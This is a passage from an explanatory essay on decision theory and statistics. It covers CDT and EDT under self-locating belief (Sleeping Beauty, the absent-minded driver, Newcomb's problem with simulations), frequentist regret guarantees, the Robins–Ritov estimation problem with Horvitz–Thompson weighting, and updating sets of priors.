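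Tewolde and colleagues report, from work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, that every optimal plan is stable under EDT and every plan that is stable under EDT is stable under CDT. Neither statement is always true in reverse. Someone might still settle for a stable plan because optimal ones can be very hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method finds the optimal plan in every such problem, even when there is only one observation and at most three steps. A plan is stable under CDT exactly when no small change improves it to a first approximation, so a program can search for one by making repeated small improvements.

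### Halving and thirding

These results require a rule for self-locating belief, and philosophers usually compare such rules using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When Beauty wakes, what probability should she give to heads? *Halvers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

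Both answers generalise. Let $N_x$ be the number of times that observation $x$ occurs. Thirding gives the probability of being in a particular situation $s$ where $x$ occurs, and halving gives the probability of a whole course of events $h$ that includes $x$ at least once:

$$\text{Thirding: } P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s)}{\mathbb{E}[N_x]} \qquad \text{Halving: } P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(h)}{P(N_x \geq 1)}$$

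If $x$ can occur only once, both rules reduce to ordinary conditioning. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both under other names. The driver's 3/5 comes from thirding. A driver who halves learns nothing from reaching an intersection, because every trip passes at least one.

Whether Beauty should bet as a halver or a thirder depends on her decision theory. Suppose someone offers her a bet at each waking that loses $3 if the coin landed heads and wins $1 if it landed tails. Tails means two wakings, so before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of −$1.50 + $1 = −$0.50. A thirder who follows CDT considers one bet at a time, calculates −$1 + $0.67 = −$0.33, and refuses. A halver who follows EDT assumes that she will accept at both wakings if the coin landed tails, calculates −$1.50 + $1 = −$0.50, and also refuses. But a thirder who follows EDT calculates −$1 + $1.33 = $0.33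 and accepts, because she counts the second waking in her probabilities and again in her winnings.

A halver who follows CDT makes the opposite mistake by not counting the second waking. She will accept a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 at each waking on tails, although a policy of accepting it loses 50 cents on average. Someone can turn either mistake into a certain loss by adding an even-money bet before Beauty goes to sleep. For example, if the thirder who follows EDT also bets $2.50 on heads, she will lose 50 cents however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

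The same pattern appears in the driver's problem.

| Decision theory and belief rule | Probability of continuing | Value before the trip |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| CDT with halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |

The last row is based on the assumption that a halfer divides the probability of each trip equally between the intersections on it. The thirder who follows EDT chooses 0.53 instead of the 1/3 found earlier because his belief about where he is changes with his choice.

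Tewolde and colleagues say that researchers have only recently understood these pairings clearly, and credit Rachael Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), among others. The two successful pairings have different guarantees. With CDT and thirding, the best policy is always stable, but worse ones may be too. With EDT and halving, an agent with only one kind of observation will choose the best policy, because it makes the same calculation as it would have made beforehand. An agent with several kinds of observation optimises its response to each one separately and may miss a better combination. Both guarantees assume that the agent can randomise afresh on each occasion, and that any other parties whose behaviour depends on its policy are exact copies of it.

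Later work extends the comparison to games with several players. *Nash equilibria* may not exist when players can forget, but *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that a CDT equilibrium always does. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a responder who cannot tell which round of offers it is. The equilibria found from the responder's beliefs during bargaining are the same as those found by having the responder commit beforehand to a probability of accepting, so an analyst can find them without deciding what the responder should believe about the round. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates the driver's story from the usual model of it and argues that the story is consistent with classical decision theory.

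### Newcomb's problem with a simulated agent

If a predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent facing Newcomb's problem cannot be sure that it is the real one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each case, CDT recommends taking one box, by an expected margin of $499,500.

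The idea also works for a less reliable predictor. Suppose she tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. Her prediction is then right 75% of the time. Before the toss, taking one box has an expected value of $750,000 and taking both has an expected value of $251,000. As with Beauty, the agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, so thirding gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box is then better by about $333,333 − $667, or $332,667. The difference before the toss, $499,000, is one and a half times as large because the agent chooses one and a half times on average.

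Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to people who merely resemble the agent. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose at two wakings and forgets the first, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If not, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

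$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

Theodora would behave this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under thirding, Dorothea has a 6/7 probability of being a simulation. With these beliefs, CDT has three stable policies: cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last is the best policy, worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and it is stable because one simulation cannot change the majority if the other two defect. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth 1.68, the lowest of any policy.

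Exact simulations can reproduce only certain polynomial functions. To cover more cases, Cooper and colleagues generalise thirding so that it needs no simulations. The agent gives each situation $s$ a probability proportional to

$$\rho_s\, \mathbb{E}[\text{number of times } s \text{ occurs}]$$

where the weight $\rho_s$ depends on how the party acting in that situation responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The agent also assumes that, if it is that party, choosing an act may only make the act more likely. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the best policy is stable under CDT with these beliefs. By "best" they mean best conditional on having the policy, as an evidential theorist would calculate it. If the prediction came from the agent's genes, for example, a causal theorist choosing a policy after birth would still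 prefer to take both boxes.

The theorem allows infinitely many sets of beliefs, because a larger weight can be paired with a smaller effect for each act. In a second version of the twins' problem, medication sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and $F$ involves a square root. One acceptable set of beliefs gives her a 5/6 probability of being Theodora, and another gives 2/3. Both support always cooperating, which is the best policy. But it is hard to see what would make either figure the *correct* probability of being someone else. Each comes from the slope of $F$, and someone who knows $F$ can calculate the best policy directly.

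Cooper and colleagues also prove that the method can fail when another party's behaviour can jump in response to a slight change in the agent's policy. In some of these problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy stable under CDT. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, expects its act to make the copy's matching act more likely, and gives no probability to situations that cannot occur. They also show that the method requires the parties to randomise independently each time they act.

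### Can self-locating beliefs replace updatelessness?

These results support a rival to UDT, which says that agents should condition on what they observe and that the apparent failures of doing so come from ignoring the possibility that they are a copy or a simulation. This view can handle counterfactual mugging if, after heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating an agent who sees tails. An agent who sees tails is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. Paying is better on average by $5,000 − $50 = $4,950, the same as before the toss, provided that the simulation cares about what the real agent will receive.

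The same approach corrects EDT in XOR blackmail. If the predictor always simulates the owner reading the letter, that reading occurs in every possible case, so an owner who halves still gives termites a probability of 1%. Paying then has an expected loss of $199 and refusing has one of $100, so the owner refuses.

In both cases, the agent would make this observation, in reality or in a simulation, whatever the facts were. Conditioning on it therefore leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, and the agent makes the same calculation as someone who evaluates whole policies. In problems like these, the rival view and UDT differ more in their explanations than in their advice. On the rival view, the agent should still care about the other outcome of the coin toss because it may not have seen the real coin. This explanation works only if the agent is willing to doubt what it sees.

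That doubt is harder to justify when the other party is clearly someone else. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma whose shoes are different colours. A twin who looks at her own shoes knows which twin she is, so a CDT agent who conditions on this will defect, even if the colour doesn't affect how either twin reasons. She will cooperate only if she gives some probability to being the other twin, despite seeing her own shoes. Cooper and colleagues allow this, suggesting that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, but accepting that means giving up conditioning in the ordinary sense.

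Self-locating beliefs also do not help an agent choose between stable policies. For example, always choosing $10 is stable in the earlier coin game with payments of $10 and $20, and the agent has to compare whole policies to rule it out.

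## Deciding without a trusted prior

An agent facing counterfactual mugging knows that the coin is fair, but people often have to decide without a probability they trust for the facts that matter. Steinhardt argued in 2012 that frequentist methods are most useful in this situation. In his view, a Bayesian method is better if the chooser has a good prior and only needs to do well on average, and a frequentist method is better if the chooser lacks a good prior or needs a guarantee.

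In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Steinhardt compares the assumptions behind Bayesian and frequentist methods. A Bayesian assumes that the data come from the prior, and can then claim that no other method does better on average. A frequentist typically assumes that at least one model in some large set predicts well, and can then limit how much worse the method will do than that model. Steinhardt thinks that the Bayesian assumption is rarely true, and that it is often hard to tell what a given prior assumes. By Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible policy fits some prior, but the statistician still has to choose the prior.

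### A guarantee for the disease test

Suppose the doctor in the disease test doesn't know how common the disease is. The minimax policy described earlier is to treat every patient with a positive result and a random 4/9 of the rest. To derive the 4/9, let $q$ be the fraction of the rest who are treated. The risk is $1 - q$ if the patient is sick and $0.2 + 0.8q$ if the patient is healthy. Raising $q$ lowers the first risk and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which is at $q = 4/9$, where both are 5/9.

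No other policy has a lower maximum risk. If 4/9 of patients were sick, always treating would have a Bayes risk of 5/9, as would following the test, and the other two deterministic policies would do worse. Every policy therefore has an average risk of at least 5/9 for that mix of patients, and its maximum risk cannot be below its average.

The table gives the expected loss per patient for different shares of sick patients.

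| Policy | 1% sick | 10% sick | 50% sick | 90% sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Follow the test | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Always treat | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Minimax | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A Bayesian doctor who thinks that 1% of patients are sick will never treat, and will do very badly if the true share is 50%. A minimax doctor avoids this mistake, but would do better by following the test if fewer than 4/9 of patients are sick, and by always treating if more than 4/9 are. The minimax guarantee is therefore useful only to a doctor who cannot tell whether the true share is above or below 4/9.

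Conditioning alone would not lead the doctor to this policy. With a prior of 4/9, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating after a negative result, and so could treat all, none or any fraction of the patients who test negative. Choosing to treat exactly 4/9 of them requires comparing whole policies.

### States where nothing helps

A reader of Steinhardt's first essay objected that if the states include every way the world might be, at least one is a disaster that no act can prevent. All policies then have the same worst case, so comparing worst cases cannot guide the choice. The reply, apparently from Steinhardt, conceded this and suggested that a solution would probably need some Bayesian ideas.

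For example, suppose some patients may have another illness, which causes a loss of 50 whatever the doctor does. Every policy in the disease test now has a maximum risk of 50, so the doctor can't use maximum risk to choose between them. The doctor can instead use *regret*, which here means a policy's risk in a state minus the lowest risk that any available policy has in that state. For patients with the other illness, every policy has a regret of 50 − 50 = 0. In each of the other states, some policy has zero risk, so regret equals risk. The policy with the lowest maximum regret is again the one with $q = 4/9$.

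Minimising the worst-case loss can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose that patients with the other illness test positive as often as healthy ones and are harmed as much by treatment. Their loss is then 50 plus the probability of treatment. A minimax doctor will treat nobody, to keep the maximum loss at 50, even though every patient with the original disease then suffers a loss of 10. A doctor who minimises maximum regret ignores the unavoidable 50 and keeps the 4/9 policy.

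However, regret depends on which other policies are available. If the clinic requires treatment after every positive result, the lowest possible risk for a healthy patient is 0.2 instead of 0. The two regrets are then $1 - q$ and $0.8q$, which are equal at $q = 5/9$. If the clinic drops the rule, the doctor should switch to $q = 4/9$, treating fewer patients with negative results but still treating everyone with a positive one. It is hard to see why an option the doctor will never use should affect the treatment of patients with negative results.

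### Learning from a billion advisers

Steinhardt's main example of a frequentist guarantee is about betting on horses. Before each race, the bettor sees how $N$ other people are betting. After the race, the bettor learns what each bet would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is the bettor's total loss over $T$ races minus the total loss of the best of those $N$ people, whom nobody can identify until the end.

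One standard method gives adviser $i$ the weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is that adviser's total loss so far and $\eta$ controls how quickly the bettor reacts to losses. Before each race, the bettor divides the stake among the advisers' bets in proportion to these weights.

The proof follows the sum of the weights. It starts at $N$, and it ends no lower than the best adviser's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that adviser's total loss. In a race where the bettor loses $\ell$, an inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the sum is multiplied by at most $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$. If the bettor's total loss is $L$, then

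$$e^{-\eta L^*} \leq N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L - L^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and gives

$$L - L^* \leq \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the regret is at most 322, or about 0.03 per race. With ten advisers, it is at most about 0.01 per race, so multiplying the number of advisers by 100 million only triples the bound. But with a billion advisers and only 100 races, the bound is 0.32 per race, which is not much help.

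The bound holds for every sequence of results, including one an opponent chose to make the bettor lose. The bettor doesn't need a prior over horses or an assumption that races resemble each other. The bound is a guarantee about a policy, because it applies to a rule for turning any history into a bet.

A guarantee of low regret doesn't mean that the bettor will make money. If the best adviser loses 0.9 per race, the bettor may lose 0.93. Regret is also calculated with the results held fixed, so it can mislead someone whose policy affects them. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day, with one adviser who always takes one box and another who always takes both. Whatever the boxes contain on a given day, taking both pays $1,000 more. An agent whose average regret shrinks to zero must therefore end up taking both boxes nearly every day, and a good predictor will leave the opaque box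 empty. The agent will have almost no regret but will earn about $1,000 a day, when always taking one box would have earned $1,000,000 a day.

Sometimes conditioning provides the same kind of guarantee. Suppose the advisers state probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. With $\eta = 1$, the weights are the advisers' likelihoods, and the weighted forecast is that of a Bayesian who starts with equal confidence in each adviser. This forecaster gives every sequence of results at least $1/N$ of the probability that the best adviser gave it. The total regret is therefore at most $\ln N$, or about 21 for a billion advisers, however many races there are and even if none of the advisers is right. As Steinhardt notes, ordinary Bayesian updating is the best strategy for this loss, though other losses require different strategies.

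### Outcomes missing with known probabilities

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a problem in 1997 in which a frequentist has a simple guarantee that a Bayesian with a natural-looking prior lacks. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a version with a sample of 1,000 people and 100,000 measurements on each.

Suppose a health service wants to know what share of its patients have some condition. It takes a random sample of $n$ patients and reads each one's long medical record, $x$. Testing is expensive, so the service tests each patient at random with a probability $g(x)$ that depends on the record. The service chose $g$, so it knows these probabilities, and none is below some positive number $\delta$. Let $R$ be 1 if the service tests the patient and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Among patients with the same record,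 the decision to test is independent of $Y$.

The unknown state is the function $\theta(x)$, which gives the probability that a patient with record $x$ has the condition. The service wants only $\psi$, the average of $\theta(x)$ over all patients. The share of tested patients who are positive could be a poor estimate of $\psi$, because the service may have tested sicker patients more often.

The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* corrects for this by weighting each tested patient by $1/g(x)$. A patient whose chance of a test was one in four counts four times, to stand in for the three similar patients whom the service did not test:

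$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{R_i Y_i}{g(x_i)}$$

For a patient with record $x$, the service tests the patient and finds the condition with probability $g(x)\theta(x)$. Dividing by $g(x)$ leaves $\theta(x)$, so the estimate is right on average for any $\theta$.

Each term in the sum is between 0 and $1/\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded quantities therefore gives

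$$P\left(|\hat\psi - \psi| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\delta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence. If $\delta$ is 1/4, the margin is 0.17 with 1,000 patients and 0.054 with 10,000. The number of measurements in each record does not appear in the formula, so longer records do not weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee is an average over possible samples, and an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu shows that it may be of little use for the sample actually drawn. In the version given in Datta and Polson's *Inverse Probability Weighting* (2026), a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. A statistician plans to pick Sambo, a typical elephant, with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. If every elephant weighs about 5 tonnes, the true total is about 250 tonnes.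 The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is about 5 tonnes if Sambo is picked and about 24,500 tonnes otherwise. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average about 250 tonnes, but neither is useful to the owner. In the health service's problem, the lower limit $\delta$ rules out such extreme weights.

### What the impossibility result says about priors

A Bayesian begins with a prior over the possible functions $\theta$ and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data:

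$$\prod_i g(x_i)^{R_i}\left(1 - g(x_i)\right)^{1 - R_i}\, \theta(x_i)^{R_i Y_i}\left(1 - \theta(x_i)\right)^{R_i(1 - Y_i)}$$

The factors with $g$ are the same for every $\theta$, so they drop out of the posterior. Unless the prior links $\theta$ to $g$, the Bayesian will reach the same posterior from the same data whatever the testing probabilities were. This follows from the likelihood principle, and it means the Bayesian doesn't use the probabilities that Horvitz and Thompson's method needs.

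Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, prove that ignoring $g$ can make an analysis fail. They construct two states that look alike to anyone who ignores it. Suppose that half of all records have a testing probability of 3/4 and the other half 1/4, distributed so irregularly that nobody could guess a record's testing probability from the record itself. In the *uniform* state, every patient has the condition with probability 5/8. In the *matched* state, each patient has it with a probability equal to their testing probability. With 1,600 patients, the average results are as follows.

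| Testing probability | Patients | Tested | Positive in the uniform state | Positive in the matched state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 800 | 600 | 375 | 450 |
| 1/4 | 800 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| Total | 1,600 | 800 | 500 | 500 |

Someone who sees only the totals finds that 5/8 of the tested patients are positive in either state, but the true share $\psi$ is 5/8 in the uniform state and 1/2 in the matched one. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate equals the true share in both states. It is (375 ÷ 3/4 + 125 ÷ 1/4)/1,600 = 5/8 in the uniform state and (450 ÷ 3/4 + 50 ÷ 1/4)/1,600 = 1/2 in the matched one.

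If there are so many kinds of record that no two patients in the sample share one, an estimate made without $g$ has the same distribution in both states. In one of the states, it must therefore be off by 1/16 or more at least half the time. A larger sample doesn't help if the number of kinds of record grows even faster. With 10,000 patients, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which uses $g$, has at most a 5% chance of an error that large in either state.

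Robins and Ritov proved that, as Robins and Wasserman word it, no estimator that ignores $g$ can be *uniformly consistent*. An estimator is uniformly consistent if, for any margin of error, the highest probability across all possible states that it misses by more than that margin falls to zero as the sample grows. A Bayesian whose prior for $\theta$ does not depend on $g$ therefore cannot have this guarantee.

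The theorem does not rule out priors that depend on $g$. It also does not show that a Bayesian with an independent prior will do badly in every state, or should expect to do badly. Ritov and colleagues prove that if some estimator is uniformly accurate at the usual rate, then any prior's posterior is accurate at that rate too, except on a set of states to which the prior gives zero probability, so the Bayesian policy is fine when judged by its own prior.

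With many unknowns, a prior can give almost no probability to states that nobody meant to exclude. For example, Ritov and colleagues draw $k$ parameters from a normal distribution with a random spread and ask how often the values have noticeably thinner tails than a normal curve. The probability is 0.82 with 5 parameters, about 0.27 with 50 and 0.0025 with 500. A statistician might choose the normal distribution only for convenience, without meaning to be nearly certain about the shape of the tails.

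### Ways to bring the probabilities back

The economist Christopher Sims replied to the example with several Bayesian methods. According to Robins and Wasserman, one was to replace the original data with the quantities $R_i Y_i / g(x_i)$ and model those. The posterior for $\psi$ then behaves like the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. They find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away the original data. Sims also suggested assuming that $\theta$ changes smoothly, so that patients with similar records have similar risks. Robins and Wasserman reply that this works for short records, but that with very long ones $\theta$ would have to be so smooth that the assumption itself would cause a large bias.

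Sims's other method, as Datta and Polson describe it, divides patients into groups with similar testing probabilities and assumes that $\theta$ and $g$ are unrelated within each group. In the matched state, this gives 3/4 (450/600) for one group and 1/4 (50/200) for the other. The groups are the same size, so the overall estimate is 1/2, which is correct. A method by Ghosh also groups the testing probabilities and weights the positive results in each group by the inverse of the group's average probability.

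Li proposed a simpler prior that draws every $\theta(x)$ from one distribution with an unknown mean. With a flat prior on that mean, the estimate is the number of positive results plus 1, divided by the number of tests plus 2. This gives 501/802, or about 0.625, in both states, which is badly wrong in the matched one. Datta and Polson show that the estimate's bias in large samples is the covariance between $\theta$ and $g$ divided by the average of $g$. In the matched state, that is 1/16 divided by 1/2, or 1/8.

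Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, extend the model of how the data arise, and derive estimators very similar to Horvitz and Thompson's that take account of the testing probabilities. Ritov and colleagues follow their suggestion to make the prior depend on $g$. They give each kind of record a prior centred on

$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{e^{\tau/g(x)}}{1 + e^{\tau/g(x)}}$$

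where $\tau$ is unknown. The value of $\tau$ that best fits the tested patients satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i = 1} \frac{Y_i - p_\tau(x_i)}{g(x_i)} = 0$$

The prediction errors therefore cancel after weighting by $1/g$, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and the posterior for $\psi$ is close to that estimate. But even with unlimited data, the same prior can lead to wrong answers to other questions, such as how common the condition is among patients whose testing probability was above some level.

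The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) keeps the independent prior and adds $g$ afterwards. It uses the posterior to simulate new patients, applies the known testing probabilities to them, and estimates the population average from the results. The estimate is close to Horvitz–Thompson only if the prior is wide. In the post's model of normally distributed outcomes, a prior as narrow as the noise in one measurement would halve the estimate when there is at most one observation of each kind. The estimate is also not the posterior mean of $\psi$, so it does not minimise posterior expected squared error.

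Robins and Wasserman accept that a Bayesian can match the frequentist estimate by manipulating the data or the prior. They call this "frequentist pursuit" and add, "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?" (Wasserman had been kinder to such hybrids a year earlier. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, wrote that Bayesian methods with frequentist guarantees deserve more attention.)

One reason to do this is that the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimate can be very noisy. Datta and Polson simulated samples of 100 from a population with 1,000 kinds of record, with testing probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. They compared four methods, including the *Hájek estimator*, which divides the weighted number of positive results by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. The typical errors below are the square roots of the methods' mean squared errors.

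| Method | $\theta$ between 0.1 and 0.9 | $\theta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Li's Bayesian estimate | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grouping, applied to Hájek | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Hájek | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.15 | 0.18 |

In these simulations $\theta$ was unrelated to the testing probabilities, which suits Li's prior. When Datta and Polson made $\theta$ rise with the testing probabilities, Li's estimate was too high. By their formula, it should settle at about 0.55 when the true value is 0.5. The grouped estimate had the lowest error in that case. Horvitz–Thompson's weakness in the other runs does not affect its guarantee, because the guarantee is about the worst state. Robins and Wasserman themselves recommend improved versions of Horvitz–Thompson, because the simple version can exceed 1 and ignores everything in the record except $g(x)$.

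### Belief or guarantee

It is harder to settle whether a prior that depends on $g$ can be an honest belief. Ritov and colleagues argue that it usually isn't. They imagine a university that surveys its students, with sampling probabilities that depend on everything it knows about them. A statistician who wants to know how many of the students are firstborn writes down a prior and then learns the probabilities. Ritov and colleagues see no reason for this to change the statistician's beliefs about who is firstborn. Robins and Wasserman add that someone can have independent priors on $\theta$ and $g$ and still be sure that the two are correlated. For example, a statistician may know that both rise with age but learn nothing about $\theta$ from the exact values of $g$.

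*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives a Bayesian reason to reject independence. Linero examines what the prior implies about *selection bias*, the difference between the average outcome among the people observed and the average in the whole population. Suppose there are a million kinds of record, and the prior makes $\theta$ and $g$ for each kind independently 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. The selection bias has a standard deviation of 0.000125, so the bias of 1/8 in the matched state is 1,000 standard deviations from zero. Few people who worry about selection bias would say that describes their beliefs. Linero also points out that measuring more things about each person should not make anyone surer that the bias is small, although under such priors it does.

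Unrelated things can also be correlated by chance. Ritov and colleagues took two unrelated images, one of a simulated jet of fluid and one of a spine, and added noise to the first. They then estimated a weighted sum of its pixels, using the second image for the weights. A Bayesian method that treated the pixels as independent draws reduced the mean squared error of the first image by about 65%. But its typical error for the weighted sum was 19.01, compared with 1.04 for the noisy pixels. The method's small errors did not cancel in the sum because the two images were correlated.

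Linero's remedy is a prior that lets outcomes vary with the probability of being observed. He argues for it only from what a Bayesian should believe about selection bias, and says he did not set out to obtain good frequentist properties. However, Ritov (2025) argues in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that priors which imitate frequentist estimators "do not represent beliefs". His main reason is that such priors often depend on the loss function and the quantity the statistician wants to estimate, so the same person would need different priors for different analyses of the same data.

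This gives a useful test. The prior centred on $p_\tau(x)$ fails it because it works for $\psi$ but not for other averages. Sims's grouping does better, since a statistician can use the same groups to estimate how common the condition is among patients with high testing probabilities. It also expresses a belief someone could hold, that whoever set the probabilities may have known which patients were likely to be ill. The dispute continues in research on treatment effects, where the probability of receiving the treatment takes the place of $g$. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) reports the criticism that, for a Bayesian, using this probability is an unnatural way to describe how the data arise.

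A sincere belief in selection bias protects the statistician who holds it, but the Horvitz–Thompson bound is a guarantee that also covers one who was sure there was no bias. Such a guarantee matters to a health service publishing a figure for readers who disagree about $\theta$. Ritov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some prior yields a Bayesian policy whose maximum risk is arbitrarily close to the minimax level. A statistician who searches for that prior by checking the risk in each state is evaluating policies to choose the prior, and conditioning on the data only to apply it.

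## Sets of priors and updates that keep to the plan

A statistician who cannot settle on one prior can keep several and judge each option by its highest expected loss under any of them. This is minimax again, but over a set of priors instead of over states. It lets people use what they know, such as how common a disease is, without making up probabilities for what they don't know. But the agreement theorem requires a single prior, so with several, the policy that looks best before the data arrive may prescribe an act that looks bad afterwards.

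### A known probability and an unknown relation

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example with two unknowns, $X$ and $Y$, each either 0 or 1. An agent sees $X$ and then guesses $Y$, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The agent knows that $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3, but knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related. For instance, two-thirds of a clinic's patients might have a condition ($Y = 1$), and each patient might carry one of two variants of an unstudied gene ($X = 0$ or $X = 1$).

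The agent's set of priors contains every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ in which $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3. Always guessing 1 has an expected loss of 1/3 under all of them. No policy has a better worst case, because $X$ and $Y$ are independent in one of these distributions, and using $X$ then cannot bring the expected loss below 1/3.

Now suppose the agent sees that $X = 0$ and conditions every prior on it. Under one prior, $X$ and $Y$ always differ, so $Y$ is certain to be 1, and under another they are always equal, so $Y$ is certain to be 0. Other priors give every probability in between. Guessing by coin toss then has the best worst case, an expected loss of 1/2. The same happens if $X = 1$, so the agent can foresee that it will abandon the plan whatever it observes.

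Statisticians use the term *dilation* when the range of probabilities for an event grows whichever result the agent observes. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, illustrate it with an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After the agent sees the first result, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

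The wider range is not a mistake in itself, since the agent really doesn't know what $X = 0$ indicates about $Y$. The trouble comes from taking the worst case separately for each observation. The probabilities of $Y = 1$ after $X = 0$ and after $X = 1$ must average 2/3, so a prior that makes 1 a bad guess after one observation makes it a good guess after the other. An agent who conditions is guarding against two different priors, and they cannot both be right. In symbols, with $\rho_P$ for posterior expected loss under prior $P$,

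$$\max_P \sum_x P(x)\,\rho_P(\delta(x) \mid x) \;\leq\; \max_P \sum_x P(x) \max_{P'} \rho_{P'}(\delta(x) \mid x)$$

The left side is the policy's actual worst case, while the right side allows a different worst prior for each observation. Always guessing 1 gives 1/3 on the left and 1 on the right. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 on both.

Tossing a coin has a higher expected loss than always guessing 1 under *every* prior in the set, so it isn't even cautious here. An agent who expects to condition in this way should accept an added loss of up to 1/6 to avoid seeing $X$. Good's theorem about free information assumes a single prior, so it does not apply to this agent.

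### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining the agent playing against a bookie, who picks a prior from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. In one game, the bookie must pick before anyone sees $X$. The agent's best strategy is then the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, which in the example is to guess 1. In the other game, the bookie sees $X$ first and then picks any prior that gives this observation a positive probability. The agent's best strategy is to condition every prior and toss a coin.

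Within each game, the same strategy is right before and after the agent sees $X$, so Grünwald and Halpern conclude there is no real inconsistency. The agent only has to be clear about which game it is playing. In the game where the bookie sees $X$ first, the information may help the bookie more than the agent, which explains why the agent would rather not have it.

Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most people who use a set of priors are not facing a bookie. The game is a way to decide what to guard against, and the late-moving bookie is a poor choice in the gene example. Whichever variant a patient carries, this bookie can pick a prior under which carriers of that variant are healthy. If he always did so, no patient would have the condition, although the agent knows that two-thirds of them do. Grünwald and Halpern note that an agent facing this bookie knows no more about $Y$ than one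 who starts with a larger set of priors. In this example the larger set contains every possible distribution of $X$ and $Y$, so an agent who conditions every prior loses the only fact they had, the two-thirds rate.

### When conditioning is optimal

Conditioning every prior works well if the set is *rectangular*, a condition that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider stated in its general form in 2003. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that can be made by combining the probabilities of $X$ from one prior in the set with the conditional probabilities of $Y$ from any priors in the set, perhaps a different one for each value of $X$. For example, $X$ might be which of two clinics a patient attends, and $Y$ whether the patient is ill. If each clinic's rate of illness lies somewhere between 30% and 60%, and the two rates have no known connection, the set allows every pair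 of rates in that range.

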